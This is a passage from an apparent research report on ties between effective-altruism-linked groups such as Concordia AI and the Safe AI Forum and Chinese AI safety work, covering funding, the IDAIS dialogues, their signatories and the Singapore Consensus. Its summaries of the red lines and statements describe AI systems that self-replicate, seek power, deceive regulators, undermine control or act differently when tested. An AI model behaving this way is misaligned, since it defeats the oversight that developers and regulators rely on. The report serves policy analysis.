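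Tse and Concordia AI also gained positions in China. By May 2024 Concordia AI was deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body behind the Chinese companies' voluntary commitments. GovAI now lists Tse as an expert member of the alliance's safety committee and an adviser to the World AI Conference on governance. He is also an AI specialist in the China Association for Science and Technology's think tank. In the podcast interview he said that Concordia AI advises government bodies and takes part in the committees that set national standards.

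These positions gave Concordia AI chances to influence Chinese rules and company promises, but they don't show that it did. A committee can appoint an outside expert for advice on a draft, or to explain Chinese policy to foreigners. The best evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after Concordia AI commented on it.

Concordia AI's most recent foreign trip, in October 2026, was mainly to explain China to Americans. Maxwell reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (2026), drawing on a Politico article, that a delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff on Chinese approaches to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider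 slowing down if the United States did. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

Concordia AI may have gained standing with Chinese committees partly because foreign governments and laboratories invite it, and with foreigners because it sits on Chinese committees. This is a reasonable way for a small organization to gain influence, but it gives Concordia AI a reason to speak well of each side to the other. Most public information about its work comes from its own reports, its newsletter and Tse's interviews.

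### Who pays for Concordia AI

In the 2024 report, Concordia AI stated that no government or political group funded it. It disclosed consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore", without naming the companies or giving the amounts. It did not mention philanthropic grants in the statement.

The fees are a possible conflict of interest, because the same report assessed the safety work of Chinese companies. Concordia AI acknowledged this and said that none of the payments were related to the report. It concluded that the developers whose disclosures it reviewed appeared to have done little about frontier safety. That unfavorable conclusion is some reassurance, but readers can't tell whether any of Concordia AI's clients were among those developers.

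Concordia AI could have received money from effective altruists through several funders. The obvious one is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Others are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists; and the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. All four have published lists of grants. We have not checked those lists for Concordia AI or the other organizations, so we don't know whether any of them received grants.

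Todd and Tse wrote in 2018 that Open Philanthropy had recently funded several organizations doing work in China, but they didn't say which. Todd also mentioned that year that he had overseen funding for someone, whom he didn't name, to work full-time on helping Western organizations learn about the country. These remarks show that effective altruists were funding work related to China before Concordia AI existed, but not that they funded Tse.

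Concordia AI's funding matters for judging the EA explanation. If the grant lists showed large and regular payments, its work would resemble the Western pattern, in which the movement supplied people, ideas and money together. If consulting fees have provided most of its income, the movement supplied a founder and many of the ideas, while Asian companies paid much of the cost. That would suggest that the ideas can spread without a rich donor, at least on the scale of one small organization.

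### The Safe AI Forum and the others

According to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), FAR.AI was the fiscal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) that year, when SAIF organized two IDAIS meetings. A fiscal sponsor receives donations and handles accounts for a project that has no legal existence of its own. A search for SAIF's early income would therefore have to include grants to FAR.AI.

Concordia AI and FAR.AI seem to have shared a purpose, since FAR.AI described its work as encouraging technical collaboration on AI safety across borders. In *Chinese AI*, Labenz suggested that Concordia AI might be the FAR.AI of China, and Tse agreed that their missions had much in common. Tse added that Concordia AI was also heavily involved in national policy and standards.

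Whether SAIF is tied to effective altruism depends on who founded and funded SAIF and FAR.AI, and this has not been checked. SAIF's Chinese partner was BAAI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the second dialogue, BAAI co-hosted the meeting in Beijing in March 2024. BAAI's founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun, both took part. On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

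The Center for AI Safety had broader but shallower contact with China, through the Chinese academics and business leaders who signed its statement on AI extinction risk in May 2023. The Carnegie Endowment thinks their inclusion helped legitimize AI safety in China, but says the subject still ranked below economic growth. Signing the one-sentence statement took little effort and did not commit anyone to research.

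The Center for AI Safety's ideas may have spread further than its statement. Its *AISN #45* (2024) describes the center's work as research, advocacy and building the field, and doesn't list China as a separate program. Yet when Concordia AI sorted Chinese safety papers by topic for its 2024 report, it adapted categories from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. These American categories make the report, one of the main descriptions of Chinese safety research, easier to compare with Western work, but they may hide topics that Chinese researchers would have grouped differently.

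The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, reached China mainly through its president, Tegmark, and its publications. Tegmark lectured for Concordia and took part in the 2024 Beijing discussion about a Chinese AI safety institute. Tse said in his 2019 talk that the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference held by the institute, had influenced Chinese thinkers. He gave equal credit to *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking's warnings, at least, reached China because he was famous. The institute's funding and its own ties to effective altruism have not been checked for this report.

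Some efforts were little more than networks of interested people. The China & Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion course on AI and China in 2023 and published its readings as a list, which volunteers updated in 2025. Gabriel Wagner, one of the list's four compilers, also writes for Concordia AI's newsletter. The "global priorities" in the group's name is a common phrase among effective altruists for the problems they think matter most. The group seems to have done more to teach foreigners about China than to persuade Chinese scientists.

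| Organization | Type of tie to effective altruism | Source | Chinese partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Founder: Tse co-wrote a guide for 80,000 Hours. Money: consulting fees disclosed, grants not checked | 80,000 Hours; *The State of AI Safety in China* | BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, AIIA |
| Safe AI Forum | Sponsor: FAR.AI, whose own tie is not checked. Founders and donors not checked | *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* | BAAI |
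| FAR.AI | Not checked | None | BAAI, through the Safe AI Forum |
| Center for AI Safety | Not checked | None | Individual signatories of the 2023 statement |
| Future of Life Institute | Not checked; Tegmark lectured for Concordia | jskatt | None established |

### Does a funder's tie make an organization effective altruist?

Even if the grant lists showed that effective altruists paid for most of SAIF's work, calling its whole Beijing meeting effective altruist would give the movement credit for reputations it did nothing to build. The scientists there included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. They were famous long before effective altruism existed, and a Chinese official who listened to them was probably responding to that fame.

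Famous scientists don't usually organize their own conferences. Someone has to invite them, find a Chinese host, draft a text and pay for the flights. If effective altruists paid for that work and nobody else would have, the meeting happened because of them, regardless of what Bengio or Yao thinks of the movement. If a university or government would have paid instead, the effective altruists' money made much less difference.

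A rule based on funding alone would also give odd results. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would make OpenAI an effective-altruist organization, and the movement would get credit for everything OpenAI has done to make AI more powerful. Both the grant's share of the budget and what it paid for matter. A donor who covers 5 percent of an organization's costs is worth mentioning, but if the donor covers 90 percent, or paid for the first year, the organization might not exist without that money.

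If the Chinese edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* led a Chinese student to worry about AI, effective altruism would deserve only part of the credit. Russell is a leading computer scientist whose standing doesn't depend on the movement. According to gpcn, the growing group of people working on China and global priorities helped support the translation. The Concordia analyst who answered jskatt reported that Huang Tiejun and HongJiang Zhang of BAAI then endorsed it. It seems fair to say that effective altruists helped Russell's ideas reach Chinese readers sooner, or reach more of them.

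The label therefore fits organizations better than the people who attend their events, and it should be used with a description of the tie. Concordia AI qualifies through its founder's history, even if it never received a grant. SAIF's only documented tie so far is its sponsor, so calling it linked is provisional. Bengio, Russell and Yao don't become effective altruists by signing a statement or having a book translated, and BAAI doesn't join the movement by hosting a meeting. If contact of this kind were enough, every Chinese group that had it would count as part of the movement, and there would be no way to ask whether the contact changed the group.

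## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: who signed what, and what came of it

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-documented contact between an organization linked to effective altruism and Chinese researchers, because the participants publish a signed joint statement. IDAIS held five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026, and there seems to have been no sixth by early October.

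FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the first meeting. They later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organized every meeting since the first and became independent of FAR.AI in the second half of 2024.

### Oxford and Beijing

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI organized it with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research center at Berkeley.

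IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four signatories with posts in China. Yao headed the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and an information science institute at Tsinghua University. Ya-Qin Zhang was founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi directed a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang was BAAI's founding chairman. Some titles on the site date from after the signing. For example, it lists Heide as director of the Safe AI Forum at a meeting held before he founded the forum.

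The group called for coordinated international action on safety research and governance. In CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Ya-Qin Zhang urged governments and companies to "invest heavily" in frontier safety, and Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained a system.

The second meeting, co-hosted by BAAI, took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Thirteen people based in China signed, including all four from the Oxford meeting. The nine newcomers were Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's chairman and director; Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University; and four people from business. The foreign signatories included Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism.

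The signatories proposed five "red lines", which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Replication and self-improvement: an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a different system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- Power seeking: a system should not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
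- Weapons: a system should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

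The ban on deception protects the other four, since a regulator who relies on tests can't enforce them against a model that hides what it can do. Most of the lines limit what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, but the line on power seeking limits only its actions. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are open to dispute, and the scientists left turning the lines into tests for later.

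They also asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, and developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a line. AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which is the only number in the statement.

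Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, attended the scientists' presentation the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the Chinese officials there "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name or quote any of them.

### The three Venice proposals

The Safe AI Forum held the third dialogue in Venice on September 5–8, 2024, with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Eleven people based in China signed, seven of whom had signed before. The new signatories were Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, research scientists at Shanghai AI Laboratory; He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the meeting, but IDAIS does not list him as a signatory.

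After mostly describing in Beijing what AI must never do, the scientists worked out in Venice who would check that those limits were kept. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

One proposal was for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, plans for a catastrophe, and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.

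Another was a "safety assurance framework", which would require developers to convince their own government that a system would not cross lines like those from Beijing. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the argument, and monitoring would continue after release.

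The scientists also wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to pay into international funds for independent research on verification, which means checking a developer's claims through methods such as outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Countries might eventually use the same methods to check each other's promises. The earlier request had been for a third of research budgets, but the new one was vaguer, asking that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

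### From deceptive AI to AI-enabled attacks

The fourth dialogue was in Shanghai on July 22–25, 2025, with the Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. It drew 15 signatories based in China, more than any earlier meeting. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Fu signed again. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed for the first time, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Wei and Hu also hold posts in AIIA, the industry alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety commitments. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his scientists are.

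The signatories declared that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to make developers test advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted "global verifiable red lines", an international body to coordinate standards, and more research on systems that are safe by design. They supported their warning with published examples of deceptive behavior, so research had at least partly shaped the statement. The same research, rather than the meeting, might also explain a later rise in Chinese papers on deception.

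The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research program, co-hosted the latest meeting at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as signatories. The full text of the declaration, in both languages, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

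The London declaration is mostly about people who would use AI to attack others. Its signatories expected groups or individuals with very few resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, with biological misuse "not far behind". Loss of control, the main worry in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears near the end among future risks. The declaration doesn't mention red lines, but the scientists wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. That ability comes close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks and may cross it.

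The requests had also become more practical. Governments were asked to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to build their own capacity to test what AI systems can do. Governments and developers were asked to set the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to write these into a legal agreement, since voluntary promises wouldn't be enough. Trusted defenders of computer networks would get the strongest models first. For biology, the priorities included compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on who can use the most dangerous models and data.

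Some of this applies mainly to Chinese companies, which release more of their strongest models openly. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the signatories thought delays mattered most for such releases. They also asked developers of open models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, a more specific demand on Chinese developers than anything in the Beijing or Venice statements.

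### Who came from Chinese companies

Nobody from a Chinese company signed at Oxford, but six business people signed at the next three meetings. Four signed in Beijing: Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI; and Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software company AsiaInfo. Tang Jie, who could equally be counted as an academic because he is a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai, where Tian Tian signed again. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed at any of the first four meetings.

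These signatories were senior, but they don't appear to have signed on behalf of their employers. The Beijing, Venice and London texts contain no promise by any company. Zhang Peng and Li Hang endorsed the request that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but their signatures did not oblige Zhipu or ByteDance to do so.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit, but ByteDance did not, although its head of research had endorsed the same red lines. The meeting may have influenced Zhipu, whose founder could decide for the whole company. He may also have attended because he already wanted Zhipu to be active on safety.

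### Later documents that may have drawn on the statements

A later text that cites an IDAIS statement is better evidence of influence than one with similar wording or some of the same authors. The weakest evidence is the organizers' own word. These are the main candidates:

- Government policies, "including China". Ya-Qin Zhang's claim in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that officials used the statements as a reference rests on the organizers' word only.
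- The Venice statement. It cites the Beijing red lines, but only shows that the dialogues built on each other. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprinted the Venice text, but Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.
- Tse's speech to ministers in Seoul in May 2024. He cited the Beijing meeting as a model, and later became a signatory himself.
- A lecture by Zeng Yi. The slides, Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, include a link to an IDAIS statement. This is a citation too, but Zeng had signed three of the statements.
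- The September 2025 petition to the United Nations. More than 200 people asked for "clear and verifiable red lines", as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported, two months after the Shanghai group had used nearly the same words. Geoffrey Hinton signed both. The evidence here is shared wording and a shared signatory.
- Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him on preventing loss of control and on "early warning and emergency response systems". The Venice statement has similar phrases, but so does ordinary planning for floods and epidemics. This is shared wording at most.
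- The commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Wei Kai and Hu Naying connect the industry alliance with IDAIS, but they signed the Shanghai statement seven months after the companies made their promises, so that signature can't explain the commitments.

The petition is probably the best evidence of influence, but it is international. Supporting Zhang's claim would take a Chinese law, standard or policy document that cites a statement or copies a distinctive passage from one, and none of these examples does that. Chinese officials seldom credit their sources, so the lack of a citation doesn't prove him wrong.

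### The Singapore Consensus

The dialogues and Concordia AI overlap most visibly in the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore first held in April 2025. Its participants try to agree on what safety researchers should study. The Singapore Consensus, the resulting report, divided the field into assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling systems after release.

A second exchange followed on May 18–19, 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presented the results in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, preparing society for attacks and accidents that are not prevented. It also put more emphasis on models that behave differently when they recognize a safety test, and on openly released models, which it placed 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.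 A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

Eight of the 14 steering committee members had signed at least one IDAIS statement: Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Tse, Xue, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai dialogue, is also on the committee. Some of the priorities closely match the London declaration, including filtered training data and DNA screening. The similarity is unsurprising with so many people in common, and neither idea was new in 2026.

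Concordia AI also helped produce the report. One of its employees, Oskar Galeev, was a lead writer alongside Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, and two other employees worked in the secretariat. An organization linked to effective altruism therefore helped write a text that governments and funders may use. But Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied four of the seven people in the secretariat, and the government might well have held the event without Concordia AI.

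The exchange reached Chinese companies that are missing from the first four IDAIS lists. The contributors include Tian Tian of RealAI and one person each from Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance. Four more came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two from CAICT. All contributed as individuals. They also agreed to something easier than the Beijing red lines, because a list of research topics doesn't oblige a company to delay a model or spend money. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

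### What such meetings can and can't do

While the first dialogue was taking shape, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was preparing a guide to such meetings. The guide, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), drew on one earlier conference, two series of meetings, handbooks about unofficial diplomacy and the writers' own judgment. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, was then at GovAI, where Tse had been an affiliate. The guide therefore helps explain what the organizers hoped to do, but it isn't an independent assessment. Guest, Aird and Heide also admitted to limited experience with such dialogues.

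They mainly hoped that the participants would understand the dangers better and take them more seriously, and that personal trust would make later agreements between governments easier. A public statement could also help. Each side might neglect safety if it believed the other would do so anyway, and that belief is harder to hold when scientists from both countries sign the same warning.

The dialogues have some precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists proposed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. America's National Institutes of Health adopted their recommendations. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, are a less encouraging precedent. President Johnson's administration avoided them for fear of political attack, and they lost credibility in America partly because their main donor seemed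 too friendly to communism.

A dialogue can't commit a government or a company. Guest and colleagues warned that participants may have little power over their own employers, and that politics may limit what people from Chinese institutions can say. They expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately with their own organizations. If they were right, much of what IDAIS achieved would leave no public trace. That makes Zhang's claim harder to test, but no more likely to be true.

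They also thought that a dialogue could do harm. They had repeatedly seen people hear that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and conclude that their own side should build it first. Participants might also lose influence at home if others accused them of helping a rival, and they might reveal technical knowledge that speeds up AI development.

The organizers have not always followed this advice. The guide suggested neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but two of the five meetings were in China, where the scientists could speak directly to officials. It also recommended spending little time on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because national security encourages rivalry, but the London meeting was largely about cyberattacks. The signatories dealt with this by focusing on criminals, terrorists and lone attackers, whom Washington and Beijing both have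 reason to fear.

### Do the same few people sign everything?

The famous signatories may give a false impression of how widely Chinese researchers share these worries. Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements. Ya-Qin Zhang also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction. Xue Lan has signed three IDAIS statements. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he spoke about existential risk in April 2026 at a US Capitol event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tegmark, another regular signatory, also attended.

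The objection is about half right. At the first four meetings, 25 people based in China gave a total of 43 signatures. Six of them (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, HongJiang Zhang, Zeng, Fu and Xue) gave 19 of those. But 14 of the 25 signed only once, and 8 of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai were new.

The organizers don't seem to have answered the objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is a passage in the 2023 guide about how many participants to replace between meetings. Guest and colleagues thought that inviting new people would build more relationships, while inviting the same people back would build stronger ones among participants who already knew how the discussions worked. They left the balance to each organizer. That is a reasonable defense of inviting Yao five times, but his fifth signature adds little evidence that concern is spreading.

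The same guide advised organizers to choose people who were already keen to improve AI safety. This helps make a meeting productive, but it means the signatories were never a representative sample of Chinese opinion. It is also the main difficulty in judging what the contact achieved, because people chosen this way might have worked on safety anyway. If the dialogues changed what Chinese scientists work on, the change is more likely to show in papers by younger signatories who run their own experiments, such as Yang Yaodong and Lu Chaochao, than in further statements by their deans.

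## Whether Chinese scientists were concerned before the organizations reached them

Earlier statements by the best-known IDAIS signatories help show how far the signatures reflect the selection of scientists who were already concerned. The six most important signatories for this question are Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who advises the government, is a useful comparison because he put his name to an early paper on catastrophic AI but has no recorded contact with a linked organization.

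"Concern" here means a dated statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Excitement about machines cleverer than people and worry about faked videos don't count. Reading a foreign book doesn't count as contact, but a concern can come from one, so the source of each idea needs checking as well as its date.

### The record up to 2021

Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chairman, has the longest record on this question. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which he argued that nothing fundamental prevents a machine from surpassing the human brain. He expected such a "super brain" to be able to keep improving itself. He acknowledged that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen", but he was mostly hopeful and thought the machine might be less narrow-minded than people are.

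Singer and colleagues found that a small group of Chinese scientists was worried by the end of the decade. Others were concerned too. ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* introduced English readers to Zhao Tingyang, an influential philosopher who considered superintelligence an existential risk and listed conditions that people should meet before building it. The comparison with Nick Bostrom is the newsletter's, so it doesn't show that Zhao got the idea from him. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), traced public anxiety about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

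BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. They covered many subjects, such as privacy and fairness, but also encouraged research on the potential risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Fu Ying led work on another set of principles that year, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable.

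Such documents were common. Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides for an ethics forum, counted at least 76 proposals for AI principles worldwide. He also sorted visions of AI into schools and put the Beijing principles under "AI for Sustainable Development", a different school from the groups best known for warning about superintelligence. The principles are good evidence that people around BAAI had heard of catastrophic risk by 2019, but much weaker evidence that they gave it priority.

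Evidence for Yao's early concern is thin. Sheehan writes in his 2024 account for the Carnegie Endowment that Yao mentioned AI safety in public talks from around 2020, but he quotes none of them.

Gao and Huang left a clearer record. They are the two senior names on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the subject. The paper lists three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and an autonomous "consciousness" that nobody controls. It proposes judging a system by its abilities, motives and behavior. It also describes an AI system that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, and warns that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

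Sheehan considers the paper notable mainly because of Gao, who was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI when Sheehan was writing. But Gao is the last of seven authors, and Huang the sixth. Supervisors are often listed near the end in this field, so the paper may express the first author's worries better than Gao's, although Gao later lectured on the topic.

A Chinese Academy of Engineering project with a 2019 number funded the paper. The project's title refers to AI *anquan* and to development that is 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", a phrase that usually refers to relying less on foreign technology. A state body therefore paid for some of China's earliest work on runaway AI, through a project whose title mostly referred to other concerns.

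The science ministry's ethical norms followed in September 2021. Sheehan sees their clause on human control as the first hint that this kind of concern had entered Chinese policy. Party leaders had said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but they seem to have meant national security and China's control over the technology. The norms went further, although they were soft law from a single ministry and didn't necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

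### Where the early ideas came from

Much of the 2021 paper drew on foreign work. The Concordia analyst who answered jskatt said its summary of alignment methods was based on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper also cited Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. Liu and the others acknowledged that AGI safety had received little attention in China and advised Chinese researchers to study the foreign debate.

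The paper shows that concern arose at Peking University without contact from a linked organization. But Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, so the paper doesn't show that this concern was independent of the movement's wider circle of ideas.

The borrowing was rather loose. Logogram finds that the three sources of danger roughly match an earlier Western scheme, but calls parts of the paper confused. For example, Liu and the others recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only copying a whole human brain would work. The paper reads as though the researchers mixed foreign arguments with their own ideas, without a specialist organization's help in drafting it.

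HongJiang Zhang's concern already had a foreign source when it was first recorded, in 2021. That year he and Huang endorsed the Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and, according to the Concordia analyst, he discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. He may have worried about the subject earlier, but no dated statement shows it. By 2024, the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) introduced him as one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards.

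Brian Tse's early work with BAAI makes it harder to tell whether Huang and Zhang were concerned before the organizations reached them. He could easily have talked to one or both of them about catastrophic risk before either endorsed Russell's book, but it is not known whether he did.

By 2020, Zeng clearly knew what the most worried Western groups thought, at least two and a half years before he signed anything with them. His slides list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's "Friendly AI", the Future of Life Institute's "Beneficial AI" and Berkeley's "Human-compatible AI", alongside a vision he called "Harmonious AI", in which people and AI live in symbiosis. This doesn't mean he shared these groups' fears, and he presented their school of thought as one of many.

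Zeng and Xue also belonged to the national expert committee on AI governance, which produced the 2021 norms. ChinaTalk describes the committee as having seven members. In a group that small, one person who had read the foreign debate could have suggested the clause on human control. The clause could also have come from ordinary engineering caution or from Asimov's fiction.

Zhang Bo's worry looks more home-grown. He helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 and has long complained that systems trained on data are fragile and hard to explain or control. In a 2022 speech, which Logogram quotes, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company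 that sells AI security products. The problem he describes doesn't depend on superintelligence, and he could have recognized it through his own research.

Chinese and foreign ideas are hard to separate clearly for people with careers like these. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before he returned to China in 2004, and he could learn what his former colleagues were discussing without the help of an organization in Beijing.

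### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Sheehan treats the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the turning point. Until then, catastrophic risk was a marginal subject in China, even while regulators were writing the country's first rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The discussion grew quickly in the first half of 2023. Yao spoke about safety more often and more urgently, and BAAI's head and Ya-Qin Zhang also spoke about it. Sheehan doesn't discuss effective altruism, and he presents the first IDAIS meeting as one of several places where Yao expressed this concern.

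ChatGPT explains the timing of the concern well, including among people who had little to do with the dialogues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, warned that year about losing control of advanced AI. Baidu was building a rival chatbot, so Li had good reason to study the technology.

But people from linked organizations quickly joined the new discussion. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), three of the more than 370 people who signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement at the end of May 2023 were from China: Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, and Zhang's Tsinghua colleague Xianyuan Zhan. On June 8 Ya-Qin Zhang hosted Max Tegmark and David Krueger at Tsinghua for a discussion of AI's risks, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss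 the Impact and Risks* (2023). Both guests had lectured for Concordia.

Two days later Yao and Russell discussed AI safety and alignment on stage at BAAI's conference. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), which uses Yao's Chinese name, reports that Russell was most worried about the apparently unconstrained competition between technology companies. The conversation seems to have been part of the safety forum that Concordia AI co-hosted. The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reports that the conference was BAAI's first with a full day on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for cooperation with China in his session. Altman was probably there more because of ChatGPT than because of Concordia AI. Concordia AI can take some credit for the safety program, but BAAI's leaders had been talking to Russell for two years and might have arranged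 something similar without its help.

Huang had already signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that spring, asking developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. He later seemed less keen on slowing down. Asked in 2025 whether safety and progress conflict, he said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields. In the same interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram finds implausible.

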